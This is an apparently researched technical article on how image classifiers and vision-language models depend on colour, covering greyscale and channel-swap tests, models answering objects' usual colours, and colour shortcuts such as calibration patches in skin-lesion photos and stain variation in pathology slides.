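Turning a picture grey tests whether a classifier needs colour to recognise a Granny Smith apple. Abid and colleagues ran this test on a few pictures and found that SqueezeNet generally did.

To test whether green is sufficient, one would paint other objects apple green and count how many the classifier labels "Granny Smith". A second set, painted an equally odd blue, would control for the strangeness of the paint. This test bears more directly on the second claim. With the numbers above, if an object's shape puts the odds against "Granny Smith" at 100 to 1, they should still be about 10 to 1 against once the object is painted green. If the classifier regularly labelled green mugs and cushions "Granny Smith", it would be giving the colour too much weight.

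Nobody appears to have run this test for Granny Smiths, although Boreiko and colleagues ran the equivalent for the watermark by stamping it on other pictures. Instead of paint, the test could use real photographs of limes, green walls and green cushions, much as Neuhaus and colleagues did for other features. Some usable pictures already exist, because one of the two channel rotations that Wagner and colleagues applied to ImageNet turns a pale red pixel (220, 100, 80) into a green one (80, 220, 100). Counting how many of the rotated strawberries and pomegranates were classified as Granny Smiths would give a first estimate of how often green is sufficient for that label.

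A red apple's shape matches the one apple class, but its colour does not. There seems to be no published count for this case either. The closest evidence comes from Singh and colleagues, who trained networks on six other image collections and swapped the colour channels of the test pictures. The networks did worse on the wrongly coloured pictures than on grey ones, the same order Tanaka and Presnell found in people. Singh and colleagues left open whether the effect is larger for objects with a diagnostic colour.

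The red-apple test would be easy to run but hard to score, because the right answer depends on what the class means. If it covers only Granny Smiths, a Red Delicious is not in it, and no label on ImageNet's list is right. If it in effect means "apple", because no other class on the list does, the right label is "Granny Smith". Even then, a classifier that weighed both cues perfectly might choose another round fruit, because in the example above a colour other than green should divide the odds by 45.

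Painting a real Granny Smith red doesn't help much, because the result looks like another variety. Painting it blue would be better, because no apple is blue and "Granny Smith" is again the best available label. People have little trouble with such pictures. Bramão and colleagues note that a blue strawberry is still recognisably a strawberry. Training a classifier on several apple varieties instead would give a red apple a correct label, but it would also make colour one of the main ways to tell the classes apart, so the task would then require heavy reliance on green.

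### When the reliance is a fault

Whether relying on green is a fault therefore depends on how the classifier will be used. A supermarket till that prices apples by variety needs a classifier that relies on green, but the same reliance is a defect for a camera that records in infrared at night.

Where the pictures are mixed, the choice depends on the proportions. Suppose that one classifier gets 95% of Granny Smiths right in colour and 10% in grey, while another ignores colour and gets 85% right in both. If a share g of the pictures is grey, the first classifier's accuracy is

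0.95 × (1 − g) + 0.10 × g = 0.95 − 0.85g

which is above 0.85 as long as g is below about 12%. In a shop with colour cameras, g is close to zero. In an archive of old newspaper photographs, it is close to one.

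## How much models depend on colour

Converting images to greyscale barely reduces the accuracy of some networks, but others lose four-fifths of their accuracy. The images and the set of classes explain more of this variation than the network's design does, so no single figure describes how much image classifiers depend on colour.

The size of a loss also depends on the measure used. A network that falls from 90% to 80% accuracy and one that falls from 20% to 10% both lose ten percentage points, but the first keeps 89% of its original accuracy and the second keeps 50%. This share, called *retained accuracy*, is accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the originals.

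### Early networks on grey pictures

Two groups measured the effect of greying in 2017 and got very different answers. In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) tested VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers, on a subset of ImageNet pictures in colour and in grey. Top-1 error, the share of wrong first guesses, rose from 27.5% to 51.1%, so the network kept 67% of its accuracy. Top-5 error rose from 10.1% to 26.4%, which means greying pushed the right class out of the top five for a net 16 pictures in every 100.

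*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) found much smaller losses. Three people and three networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16) classified pictures from 16 broad categories, half in colour and half in grey. Greying lowered accuracy by 4.8% on average for the networks and 1.9% for the people. The people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern. This was meant to make the comparison fair, because the networks process a picture in a single pass.

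The number and fineness of the classes could account for much of this gap. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a network gives these shares to a photograph of a golden retriever:

| Picture | Golden retriever | Labrador | Other dogs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Grey | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the network identifies the dog's breed correctly in the colour image but not in the grey one. If every breed counts as "dog", it is correct both times, and the share it assigns to "dog" falls only from 0.90 to 0.85. Broad categories hide confusions between similar classes, which are the errors that removing colour is most likely to cause.

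The choice of categories matters too. Five of the 16 were animals (such as bears and elephants), five were vehicles and six were everyday objects such as bottles and chairs. None is a fruit, and most come in many colours. (An elephant does have a typical colour, but greying can't remove it.)

Accuracy can fall sharply without colour even on broad categories, if the whole category depends on colour. GoogLeNet's accuracy fell 60% on greyscale images of fruit, even though confusing one fruit with another counted as correct. The small average loss in the 16-category test is therefore weak evidence that networks can recognise apples without colour.

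### Six picture collections in three versions

Singh and colleagues made the first broad comparison across datasets. They trained networks on six datasets in normal colours and tested them on normal, grey and incongruent versions of the test images. They made the incongruent images by rotating the colour channels, which turns apple green into dark pink but leaves edges and textures in place.

These are the accuracies of a ResNet-18 trained from random weights:

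| Collection | Classes | Normal | Grey | Channels swapped | Retained in grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (objects and animals) | 10 | 70.3% | 64.1% | 52.5% | 91% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets (breeds) | 37 | 68.6% | 47.8% | 31.8% | 70% |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures, mixed) | 100 | 59.1% | 29.9% | 22.9% | 51% |
| Tiny ImageNet (mixed) | 200 | 40.9% | 19.4% | 15.5% | 47% |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 200 | 61.4% | 12.4% | 6.0% | 20% |
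| Oxford Flowers (flower species) | 102 | 92.0% | 16.9% | 9.7% | 18% |

In every row, normal colours are easiest, grey is harder and wrong colours are hardest. People show the same order, but with far smaller differences. Singh and colleagues also found this order with MobileNet-v2, DenseNet-121 and BagNet-9, which processes only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and so cannot use an object's overall outline. They concluded that colour dependence has more to do with the task than with the architecture, because the gaps varied much more between collections than between networks.

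Wrong colours may do more harm than grey because they mislead the network, or simply because they make pictures less like its training data. Singh and colleagues measured how far each change shifts the distribution of pixel values, on a scale where 0 means no change. Swapping colour channels shifted it more than greying did in all six datasets (0.10 against 0.06 for STL-10, for example).

One proposed explanation for the differences between collections is the number of classes, since the two collections with the fewest classes lost the least accuracy. That can't be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-100 and Oxford Flowers have almost the same number of classes, yet the CIFAR-100 network kept 51% of its accuracy and the Oxford Flowers network kept 18%. The measure of pixel change fits the ranking about as well. Greying altered the bird and flower pictures most (0.10 and 0.09) and the pet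 pictures least (0.04), so the networks lost the most accuracy where the photographs were most colourful. Six collections are too few to choose between these explanations.

Classifying birds and flowers is also a different problem from recognising ImageNet's apple, because many bird species share a body shape and differ in plumage. A good classifier therefore has to use colour, as a classifier of apple varieties would. But the task alone does not explain a retained accuracy as low as 20%, because better training of the same network more than tripled it.

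### Pretraining and colour augmentation

Singh and colleagues compared four ways of training ResNet-18. The first started from random weights. The second fine-tuned weights already trained on ImageNet by continuing to train them on the new collection. The third added colour augmentation, which randomly changes the hue, saturation, contrast and brightness of each training picture. The fourth also swapped colour channels at random in a first stage, then finished with ordinary colour pictures.

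| Collection and training | Normal | Grey | Channels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, from random weights | 61.4% | 12.4% | 6.0% |
| Birds, fine-tuned | 77.4% | 31.0% | 17.6% |
| Birds, colour augmentation | 75.1% | 38.9% | 34.1% |
| Birds, channel-swap stage | 71.5% | 45.4% | 69.9% |
| Flowers, from random weights | 92.0% | 16.9% | 9.7% |
| Flowers, fine-tuned | 97.4% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Flowers, colour augmentation | 97.5% | 78.8% | 76.4% |
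| Flowers, channel-swap stage | 97.2% | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-100, from random weights | 59.1% | 29.9% | 22.9% |
| CIFAR-100, fine-tuned | 61.4% | 34.1% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-100, colour augmentation | 60.1% | 36.7% | 34.7% |
| CIFAR-100, channel-swap stage | 60.2% | 37.8% | 45.8% |

Pretraining raised accuracy on grey pictures in all six collections, and Singh and colleagues interpret this as lower dependence on colour. Dependence clearly fell for flowers, where the gap between accuracy in colour and in grey shrank from 75 points to 33. But much of the benefit of pretraining was higher accuracy on colour and grey pictures alike. On birds, it raised accuracy by 16 points in colour and 19 in grey, so the gap narrowed by only 3 points. On STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet the gap widened slightly, from 6.2 to 7.5 points and from 21.5 to 23.1.

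Colour augmentation helped more consistently, narrowing the gap in every collection. Accuracy on normal pictures hardly changed, except for birds, where it fell by 2.3 points.

With the last method, the bird network scored 69.9% on swapped pictures after the channel-swap stage, almost as much as in normal colours, but only 45.4% on grey ones. A network that had stopped using colour would do equally well on all three. More likely, this one had learned to recognise birds in several colour schemes, because its first stage of training included swapped pictures, probably with the same swap used in the test. This training prepared it much less well for grey pictures. A high score on recoloured apples would similarly be weak evidence that a network could recognise grey ones.

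### Faces, where colour says little

Some networks trained on colour photographs hardly use colour. In *What's color got to do with it?*, Bhatta, Mery and colleagues (2023) tested two face matchers, which are programs that score how alike two photographs of faces are. They compared the scores for pairs of colour photographs with those for grey copies of the same pairs. The scores correlated at about 0.97 for one matcher and 0.96 for the other, and removing colour did not consistently raise or lower them.

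Between 6% and 8% of the pictures in three common face datasets were already grey, and 34% to 60% of the people had at least one grey picture. These grey pictures might have taught the networks to ignore colour. To check, Bhatta and colleagues removed them from one dataset, then trained networks either on the remaining colour pictures or on grey copies of those pictures. ResNet-101, a deep network, did equally well with either training set on standard tests made up mainly of colour photographs, but the shallower ResNet-18 was significantly less accurate when trained on the grey copies.

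A better explanation is that colour doesn't identify people well in photographs taken under varied lighting. Bhatta and colleagues found that one person's skin colour varies widely between pictures. The skin of a Granny Smith, by contrast, is nearly always green. The comparison fits the view that a network relies on colour when colour consistently predicts the label, whether or not it was trained on grey pictures.

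### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer networks lose less, at least on broad categories. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* repeats the 16-category test with 12 networks and 20 people. For each network it adds up the shares of all the ImageNet classes in a category, and counts the answer as right if the total for the correct category exceeds 0.5. A selection of the results:

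| Viewer | Parameters (millions) | Retained accuracy in grey |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 99.9% |
| EfficientNet | 30.0 | 98.7% |
| CLIP ViT | 86.6 | 98.4% |
| ViT | 86.6 | 97.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 28.6 | 96.9% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 25.6 | 94.8% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 25.6 | 92.4% |
| ConvMixer | 21.1 | 89.1% |
| MobileNetV3 | 5.4 | 85.9% |

The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same design and size, so the difference between them comes from the training. The smallest network lost the most, which agrees with the results for shallow face matchers and for SqueezeNet, the small network in the apple test. But size is only a rough guide to the loss, since ConvMixer lost far more than networks that were not much larger.

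These figures probably understate how much the networks depend on colour. The test used 50 pictures per category, and the experimenters chose most of them because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence. A picture that a network recognises easily can lose more information before the network's answer changes. The categories again include no fruit.

The drop in accuracy is larger across the full set of 1,000 ImageNet classes. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports that its baseline network scores 73.9% in colour and 62.5% in grey, so it retains 85% of its accuracy. VGG-M retains 67%. The baseline network still makes about 5,700 more mistakes in grey than in colour on the 50,000 validation pictures.

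The same experiment gives a rare hint about how much of the loss is necessary. It used distillation, which trains one network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). When the teacher worked without colour information, the student scored 74.6% on colour images and 69.5% on grey ones. Distilling the baseline from itself gave 74.7% and 63.0%, so distillation alone did not produce the improvement. The student of the colour-blind teacher lost 5.1 points from greying, less than half the baseline's 11.4, and was no worse than the baseline in colour. At least half of the baseline's loss was therefore avoidable without reducing accuracy on ordinary pictures.

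Measurements inside newer networks also suggest that colour plays a modest part. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions, represents each picture as an embedding. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) compares the embeddings of artworks with those of their grey copies and finds an average cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction. This is hard to interpret without knowing how similar the embeddings of two unrelated pictures would be. A small average shift could also move a grey apple across the boundary between two classes.

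Removing colour does much more harm in robot control. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) tests a model that takes camera pictures and written instructions and outputs movements. Greying the pictures cut its success rate from 81.2% to 0.0% on one set of tasks and from 89.4% to 10.0% on another. A version trained with augmented pictures succeeded about 80% of the time on the first set and 90% on the second, in both colour and grey. The tasks rarely required the robot to tell objects of the same shape apart by colour, so the first model failed without a cue that it hardly needed. But small errors add up over the long series of movements a robot has to get right, so the model could have failed these tasks while still recognising the objects.

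### Class-by-class results for fruit

None of these averages is specific to fruit. The clearest measurement is still GoogLeNet's 60% loss, and that network's design dates from 2014.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* includes a class-by-class analysis of ImageNet using a ResNet-50. Scrambling small patches of the image hurt performance more than removing colour in 94% of classes, and blurring away texture did so in 78%. Its examples of classes with unusually strong colour reliance are sunglass, tank suit, ladle, coffeepot, chain and tam-tam (a gong), none of which is a fruit.

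That is surprising after the GoogLeNet results, in which most manufactured objects lost little accuracy. The list gives examples, not a ranking, so fruit could still have lost a lot. Retained accuracy can also mislead for classes that a network often gets wrong even in colour. A network that recognises 20 of 50 ladles in colour and 12 in grey keeps 60% of its accuracy, and so does one that goes from 45 lemons to 27, although the first lost 8 pictures and the second lost 18. Some of the classes are also nearly the same as another class. ImageNet has both "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and any slight change to a picture could switch the network's prediction from one to the other.

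No published figure for Granny Smith itself seems to exist for any network of the past few years.

### Models that answer questions about pictures

The classifier in the apple test used colour as evidence for the object. A vision-language model, which answers written questions about pictures, can make the reverse mistake and infer an object's colour from what the object is. When it recognises a strawberry, it may answer "red" even if the strawberry in the picture is blue, because "red" appears with "strawberry" in its training text.

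The two mistakes involve different probabilities. Classifying an object by its colour depends on the probability of the object given the colour, while the question about the strawberry concerns the probability of the colour given the object. A model could rely heavily on one association and hardly at all on the other, so its score on one test is weak evidence of how it would score on the other.

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, built the Visual CounterFact dataset to create conflicts between an object's colour in a picture and its usual colour. They took objects with well-known colours from a set of human ratings and the class lists of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For each object, they found a photograph on a white background and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, check that the colour was right and the picture realistic. They chose a new colour from the five common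 colours that another model rated least likely for the object. They then cut out the object with segmentation software and changed its hue without changing its shading or texture. This gave 575 normal pictures and 575 recoloured ones.

They asked three models two questions about each picture. One was about the object shown ("What color is this strawberry?") and the other about the kind of object in general ("What color are most strawberries?"). The table gives the share of right answers:

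| Model | "This", normal | "This", recoloured | "Most", normal | "Most", recoloured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next-7B | 82.1% | 81.7% | 84.2% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.2% | 83.7% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 86.8% | 82.6% | 84.5% | 43.3% |

Recolouring lowered accuracy on questions about the object in the picture by only 0.4 to 4.2 points, and the remaining mistakes were typically between similar colours, such as gold for orange. The large failure came when the models were asked about strawberries in general and often gave the colour in the picture. This is the opposite of calling a blue strawberry red, which replaces the colour shown with the usual one.

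Golovanevsky and colleagues read off the most likely answer after each layer of LLaVA-Next. When the model was asked the "most" question about a recoloured picture, the probability of the usual colour rose in the middle and later layers, and the probability of the colour shown often overtook it near the end. They also computed the average difference between a model's internal states for the two questions. Adding this difference while the model processed a question switched 92.5% of the colour answers, on average, from the usual colour to the one shown. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies the same conflict with similar questions, but only on pictures for which the model answers both questions correctly, so it can help explain how models resolve the conflict but can't show how often they get it wrong.

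### Drawings with little or no colour

Newer models do report an object's usual colour when the picture contains less colour information. For *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026), Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues took black-and-white line drawings of 220 objects and coloured in anything from none to all of each object, in small square patches. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3.5-9B and 173 people, "What color is the [object] in the image?"

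Four of the five models named a colour for 15% to 25% of the objects with no colour at all. Claude Opus 4.6 never did, and neither did the people. With plain shapes such as pentagons, which have no usual colour, the models did not make this mistake. The association with the object is therefore the likely cause, and poor colour vision is not. (People chose from three buttons, one of which was "white", so they may have found the right answer easier to see than the bare question made it.)

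When 20% of a drawn object was in its usual colour, all five models gave that colour for most objects, whereas about 70% of people's answers were still "white". Even Opus 4.6, which matched people when up to 10% of the object was coloured, named the usual colour much more often than people did when 20% to 40% was coloured.

There is no single right answer for the colour of an object that is one-fifth red, so Nemitz and colleagues also asked how much of an object must be red before one calls it red, then checked whether the answers followed that rule. GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases for objects in their usual colour. In one example, it stated a threshold of 50%, described an apple as "predominantly white" and still answered "red".

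People also departed from their rules, but more regularly. Those who gave a rule before seeing the drawings set the threshold at 60% on average but switched at about 33%. Those who gave it afterwards said 52% and switched at 26%. Nemitz and colleagues attribute this to a known tendency to overestimate how much of an area is coloured. The gap did not depend on whether the object was in its usual colour. The models could estimate the coloured area accurately, so overestimation does not explain why they departed from their rules.

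### Odd colours in invented scenes

A benchmark from November 2026 gives much lower scores for object colour. In *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 write descriptions of scenes that defy common sense, such as a black banana or a cat larger than a house, and had an image generator draw them. Five people checked the results. Each picture comes with six multiple-choice questions with five options each, and one of the six is about colour.

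To break down the results by type of question, Lin and colleagues hand-picked the questions whose right answers clash with what is usual. On the colour questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 46%. The other seven models scored between 27% and 35%. From lowest to highest, they were Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, DeepSeek-VL-7B, LLaVA-NeXT-8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1. Guessing would give 20%.

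The published percentages for all six question types are consistent with a set of 711 questions, exactly 100 of them about colour. With 100 questions, the standard 95% confidence interval around a score of 32% runs from about 23% to 41%, so the ranking of those seven models is unreliable.

The hand-picked questions are also much harder than the benchmark as a whole. The benchmark's main score counts a picture as correct only if the model gets all six questions right. GPT-4.1 did this for 60% of the pictures, and people did it for 96%. GPT-4.1 must therefore have got the colour right in at least 60% of all the pictures, compared with 35% of the selected ones. Scores near 30% come from questions chosen to be difficult, so they don't measure how often models misreport colours in general.

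The scores also don't show whether the wrong answers were the usual colours. The models tended to choose options A and C and avoid E, and the scoring software counted any reply without a recognisable letter as A. Either could cause an answer to be marked wrong even when the model had identified the right colour.

Visual CounterFact suggests that the scene also adds difficulty. LLaVA-Next-7B named the colour of a recoloured object correctly 82% of the time on that test, while the similar LLaVA-NeXT-8B scored 30% on the hand-picked questions. Visual CounterFact shows a single object on a white background, while the hand-picked questions use invented scenes with at least two objects, so a model can also attach the right colour to the wrong object.

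Not knowing colour words probably doesn't explain these mistakes. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) showed six models plain patches of colour with no objects. The models agreed with human names 83% to 100% of the time on 111 strong, typical colours, and 64% to 83% of the time on a full set of 330 that included duller and in-between colours. Difficulty naming some colours could explain answering "gold" instead of "orange", but is unlikely to explain calling a black banana yellow.

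### Related biases and newer models

Models also tend to give the usual answer when the question is not about colour. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on counting questions about altered versions of familiar pictures, such as a chicken with a third leg or an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1 got every unaltered picture right but averaged 17% on the altered ones. About 76% of all their answers were the usual number for the subject shown. Masking out the background raised accuracy by 21 points, so the background had helped to trigger the usual answer.

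*Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* (Ide, Yamada and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether the colour of words affects how models judge the sentiment of a sentence. It showed models pictures of written sentences that mixed praise and criticism, changing only the colour of certain words. The models had to label each sentence positive, neutral or negative, scored as +1, 0 or −1. For Qwen2-VL-7B, colouring the positive words green or blue raised the average score by up to 0.42, and colouring the negative words red lowered it by up to 0.48. The scores of two LLaVA models shifted by at most 0.06, and IDEFICS2-8B fell in between. In longer sentences with praise in one half and criticism in the other, Qwen2-VL-7B followed the second half, and colour made no difference. The task involves no objects, but the mistake is like the apple classifier's, because colour is used as evidence for something else.

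Most of these results are for older models. Lin and colleagues published their benchmark in November 2026, but the newest model in it is GPT-4.1, from 2025. Nemitz and colleagues tested the most recent models with their drawings, and the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and the other four on uncoloured objects suggests that at least this mistake can disappear. Nobody appears to have published object-colour results for the models released since.

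All of them also lack an equivalent of the apple test, which would mean showing a vision-language model a grey Granny Smith and asking what it is. The question "What color is this strawberry?" names the object, so it cannot test whether a model needs red to recognise a strawberry. "An apple" would be a good answer to the open question about the Granny Smith, though ImageNet's list does not allow it.

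## Colour shortcuts in medical images and under deliberate manipulation

Medical classifiers can also learn to rely on colour cues. Their mistakes can delay treatment, whereas mistaking a grey apple for a mortar does little harm. The best-documented case involves photographs of skin lesions, where the cue is a coloured patch next to the lesion.

### Coloured patches beside benign lesions

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) publishes a large archive of close-up skin photographs, which researchers use to train classifiers to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. Many of the photographs of benign lesions show a coloured patch on the skin. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) calls the patches band-aids, while *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) describes them as colour calibration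 charts. The patch is not part of the lesion, so it is a much clearer example of an artifact than the green of an apple, which belongs to the apple itself.

Nauta and colleagues counted patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign pictures (46%) and in none of 2,506 malignant ones. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports patches in 9,209 of 19,370 benign pictures from a slightly different download. In this data, every lesion photographed with a patch is benign, whereas about 20% of those without one are malignant. A network that classifies every picture with a patch as benign is therefore correct on its training data. The danger is that it would also classify a malignant lesion as benign if someone photographed it beside a patch, which could easily happen before anyone knows the diagnosis.

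Nauta and colleagues trained a VGG16 classifier on the archive, then copied patches from benign pictures and pasted them into malignant test pictures. They discarded pictures in which the patch overlapped the lesion, which left 361. The classifier's sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions it identifies as malignant, fell from 88.6% to 19.1%.

When shown whole pictures of the 361 cancers, the classifier caught about 320 without the patch and 69 with it. The 251 it missed after the patch was added are about 78% of those it had first classified correctly. Nauta and colleagues give this share as 69.5%, but that is the share of all 361.

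The patches might have hidden something useful, so Nauta and colleagues also filled the same areas with artificial skin, which caused no comparable drop. They then trained a second classifier on copies of the pictures with the patches painted out. This classifier could not have learned to associate patches with benign lesions, yet its sensitivity still fell from 83.9% to 51.2% when patches were added. Nearly half of the original drop may therefore be unrelated to the learned shortcut. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the second classifier made these errors because its training pictures contained no patches.

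Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, found a much sharper contrast. They trained four kinds of network on skin pictures in which half of the nevi (ordinary moles) had patches, and trained the same four on pictures with no patches. They then blended patches gradually into ten melanoma pictures that the networks had classified correctly, using five patches for each. The table shows how far the output moved per blending step, in percentage points:

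| Network | Trained with patches | Trained without patches |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.531 | 0.061 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.495 | 0.018 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.519 | 0.001 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.208 | 0.016 |

On average, the ResNet18 trained with patches ended up classifying the melanomas as healthy. The predictions of the networks trained without patches hardly changed, unlike those of Nauta and colleagues' second classifier. The difference may be because Nauta and colleagues adjusted only VGG16's final layers and kept its ImageNet features, which may respond strongly to any vivid colour. Only ten melanomas were tested, but the pattern was the same in all four network designs, including a vision transformer.

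### Why the test scores looked normal

Removing a patch reduces the classifier's accuracy less than adding one. When Nauta and colleagues painted the patches out of benign test images, the share of benign lesions that the classifier correctly identified (its specificity) fell from 99.9% to 78.8%.

However, specificity was only 53.7% on benign pictures that never had a patch. Removing the patches accounts for only 21 points of the 46-point gap between 99.9% and 53.7%. The rest of the gap suggests that patches tend to appear beside lesions that are easier to classify anyway. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) suggests this may be because the pictures with patches consistently show the lesion at a smaller scale.

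Many studies only compare results on pictures with and without patches. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026), for example, reports that a classifier scored 87.5% on pictures with patches and 61.5% on clean ones. Such a gap reflects both the classifier's reliance on the patches and the difficulty of the lesions, and only adding or removing patches can separate the two effects.

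The usual summary figures hide the problem almost entirely. Nauta and colleagues' classifier had an overall specificity of 75%, which averages near-perfect results on half of the benign pictures with results close to chance on the other half. Rieger and colleagues report the AUC, which is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen malignant picture a higher malignancy score than a randomly chosen benign one. On test pictures without patches, their network reached an AUC of 0.87 when trained on all the pictures and 0.88 when trained without the patch pictures. The network had learned about lesions as well as patches, and the test set contained no malignant lesions beside patches, where the two cues would conflict.

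A weak correlation doesn't rule out a shortcut either. The patches appear only in benign pictures, but by Nauta and colleagues' counts their correlation with the benign label is only about 0.30, because more than half of the benign pictures lack one. The same caution applies to the weak correlations that *ICON decomposition* (2026) found for other artifacts in ISIC's 2019 training set, where red colour goes with benign moles (r = 0.22) and rulers go with melanoma (r = 0.18).

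Ink has the opposite effect. Dermatologists often mark suspicious lesions in blue or purple ink before a biopsy. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, drew such marks on generated pictures of plain skin and showed them to OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, a small open model that answers questions about pictures. The marks raised the predicted probability of malignancy on dark skin with or without worked examples in the prompt, but on light skin only without them. The prompt can therefore change how strongly this kind of model relies on a cue, even though the model's weights stay the same.

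### Skin tone in Fitzpatrick17k

A patch is easier to identify as a shortcut than skin tone is, because the patch lies outside the lesion, while skin tone is a characteristic of the patient and affects how a skin condition looks.

Abid and colleagues applied CCE, their method of explaining mistakes through added or removed concepts, to a classifier of 114 skin conditions. They trained the classifier on Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of 16,577 skin pictures labelled by skin type, with 7,755 of the lightest types, 6,089 of the middle ones and 2,168 of the darkest. The imbalance is worse for allergic contact dermatitis, a rash caused by touching something the patient is allergic to. The training data had 259 pictures of it on light skin, 137 on intermediate skin and 24 on dark skin.

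The classifier misclassified 24 test images of this condition on dark skin. For 23 of them, CCE ranked "dark skin type" among the three concepts whose removal would most help correct the prediction. Abid and colleagues take this as a sign of bias in the training data, and a dermatologist judged the explanations plausible.

The imbalance is a good reason to expect poor results on dark skin, but the 23 out of 24 is weaker evidence than it seems. The classifier was right only 20% of the time overall, so it also misclassified most pictures of light skin. CCE can select a concept for removal only if it detects that concept in the picture, which makes it more likely to select "dark skin type" in any picture of dark skin. It would be useful to repeat the test with a classifier trained on equal numbers of dark-skinned and light-skinned pictures. If CCE selected dark skin just as often, the original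 result would be little evidence about dermatitis.

The counts are also puzzling. Abid and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of the pictures to training and 20% to testing. With 24 dark-skin pictures of the condition in training, the test set should contain about six, so at least one of the two counts of 24 probably describes a different set of pictures.

Even if CCE's explanation is correct, skin colour needs a different remedy from the patches. A classifier can safely ignore calibration charts, but one that ignored skin colour altogether might miss real signs of disease, because inflammation looks different on dark and light skin. It needs more training images of the condition on dark skin.

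### Stain colour in tissue slides

Pathologists usually stain tissue with two dyes before examining it under a microscope. Hematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns most of the rest pink. The exact shades depend on the laboratory's procedure and on the scanner that digitises the slide, so the same tissue can look different at two hospitals.

Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, measured how much the shades matter by changing them in software and leaving the tissue alone. Their method starts from the optical density of each colour channel,

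OD = −log(I / I₀)

where I is the pixel's value and I₀ is the value for clear glass, typically 255. The logarithm is useful because the densities of overlapping dyes add up. A dye that halves the light gives a value of about 128, and twice as much of it gives about 64. Each pixel's density is then approximately

OD ≈ i_H s_H + i_E s_E + i_R s_R

Here s_H and s_E are the colours of the two dyes, i_H and i_E are their amounts, and the last term is whatever the dyes do not explain. To simulate another laboratory, Schoenpflug and colleagues kept the pattern of dye across the tissue but replaced the dyes' colours or overall amounts with values from a library of real slides.

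They tested 306 classifiers on slides from 738 patients with bowel cancer. The task was to detect microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of some tumours. On the original slides, the AUC ranged from 0.769 to 0.911. The changes were:

| Simulated stain | Median change in AUC | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | −0.005 | 0.045 |
| Strong | +0.001 | 0.044 |
| Dyes of distinct colours | −0.001 | 0.032 |
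| Dyes of similar colours | −0.006 | 0.078 |

The typical classifier lost very little, but the worst lost 0.078. Classifiers with a higher AUC on the original slides were only slightly more stable, so that AUC is a poor predictor of which ones will work well on slides from a new laboratory.

AUC may also understate the practical harm, since it depends only on how a classifier ranks the slides. If a new stain raised every score by the same amount, the AUC would stay the same, but more scores would cross a fixed threshold and more patients would receive a positive result. Schoenpflug and colleagues leave such shifts to future work.

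AUC can fall even if a classifier has not learned a shortcut. Making the two dyes similar, much like partly greying the image, makes nuclei harder to tell from their surroundings. A stain shortcut could arise only if the colour predicted the label, for example because one hospital supplied most of the slides for one type of cancer.

There is good evidence that pathology models encode information a classifier could use for such shortcuts. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten foundation models, which are large networks trained on many slides and used as a base for classifiers. Their embeddings identified the hospital more accurately than the type of cancer. When classifiers built on these models confused two cancers, the study traced the errors to similar-looking slides of another class from the same hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*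 (2025) reports that all but one of the ten models identified the hospital with 93% to 99% accuracy.

Colour is only part of what identifies a hospital's images, though. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) lists scanners, surgical technique and laboratory protocols alongside staining. Scanners also affect the colour itself. In the library that Schoenpflug and colleagues used, the difference between the two dye colours varied more between scanners than between staining procedures.

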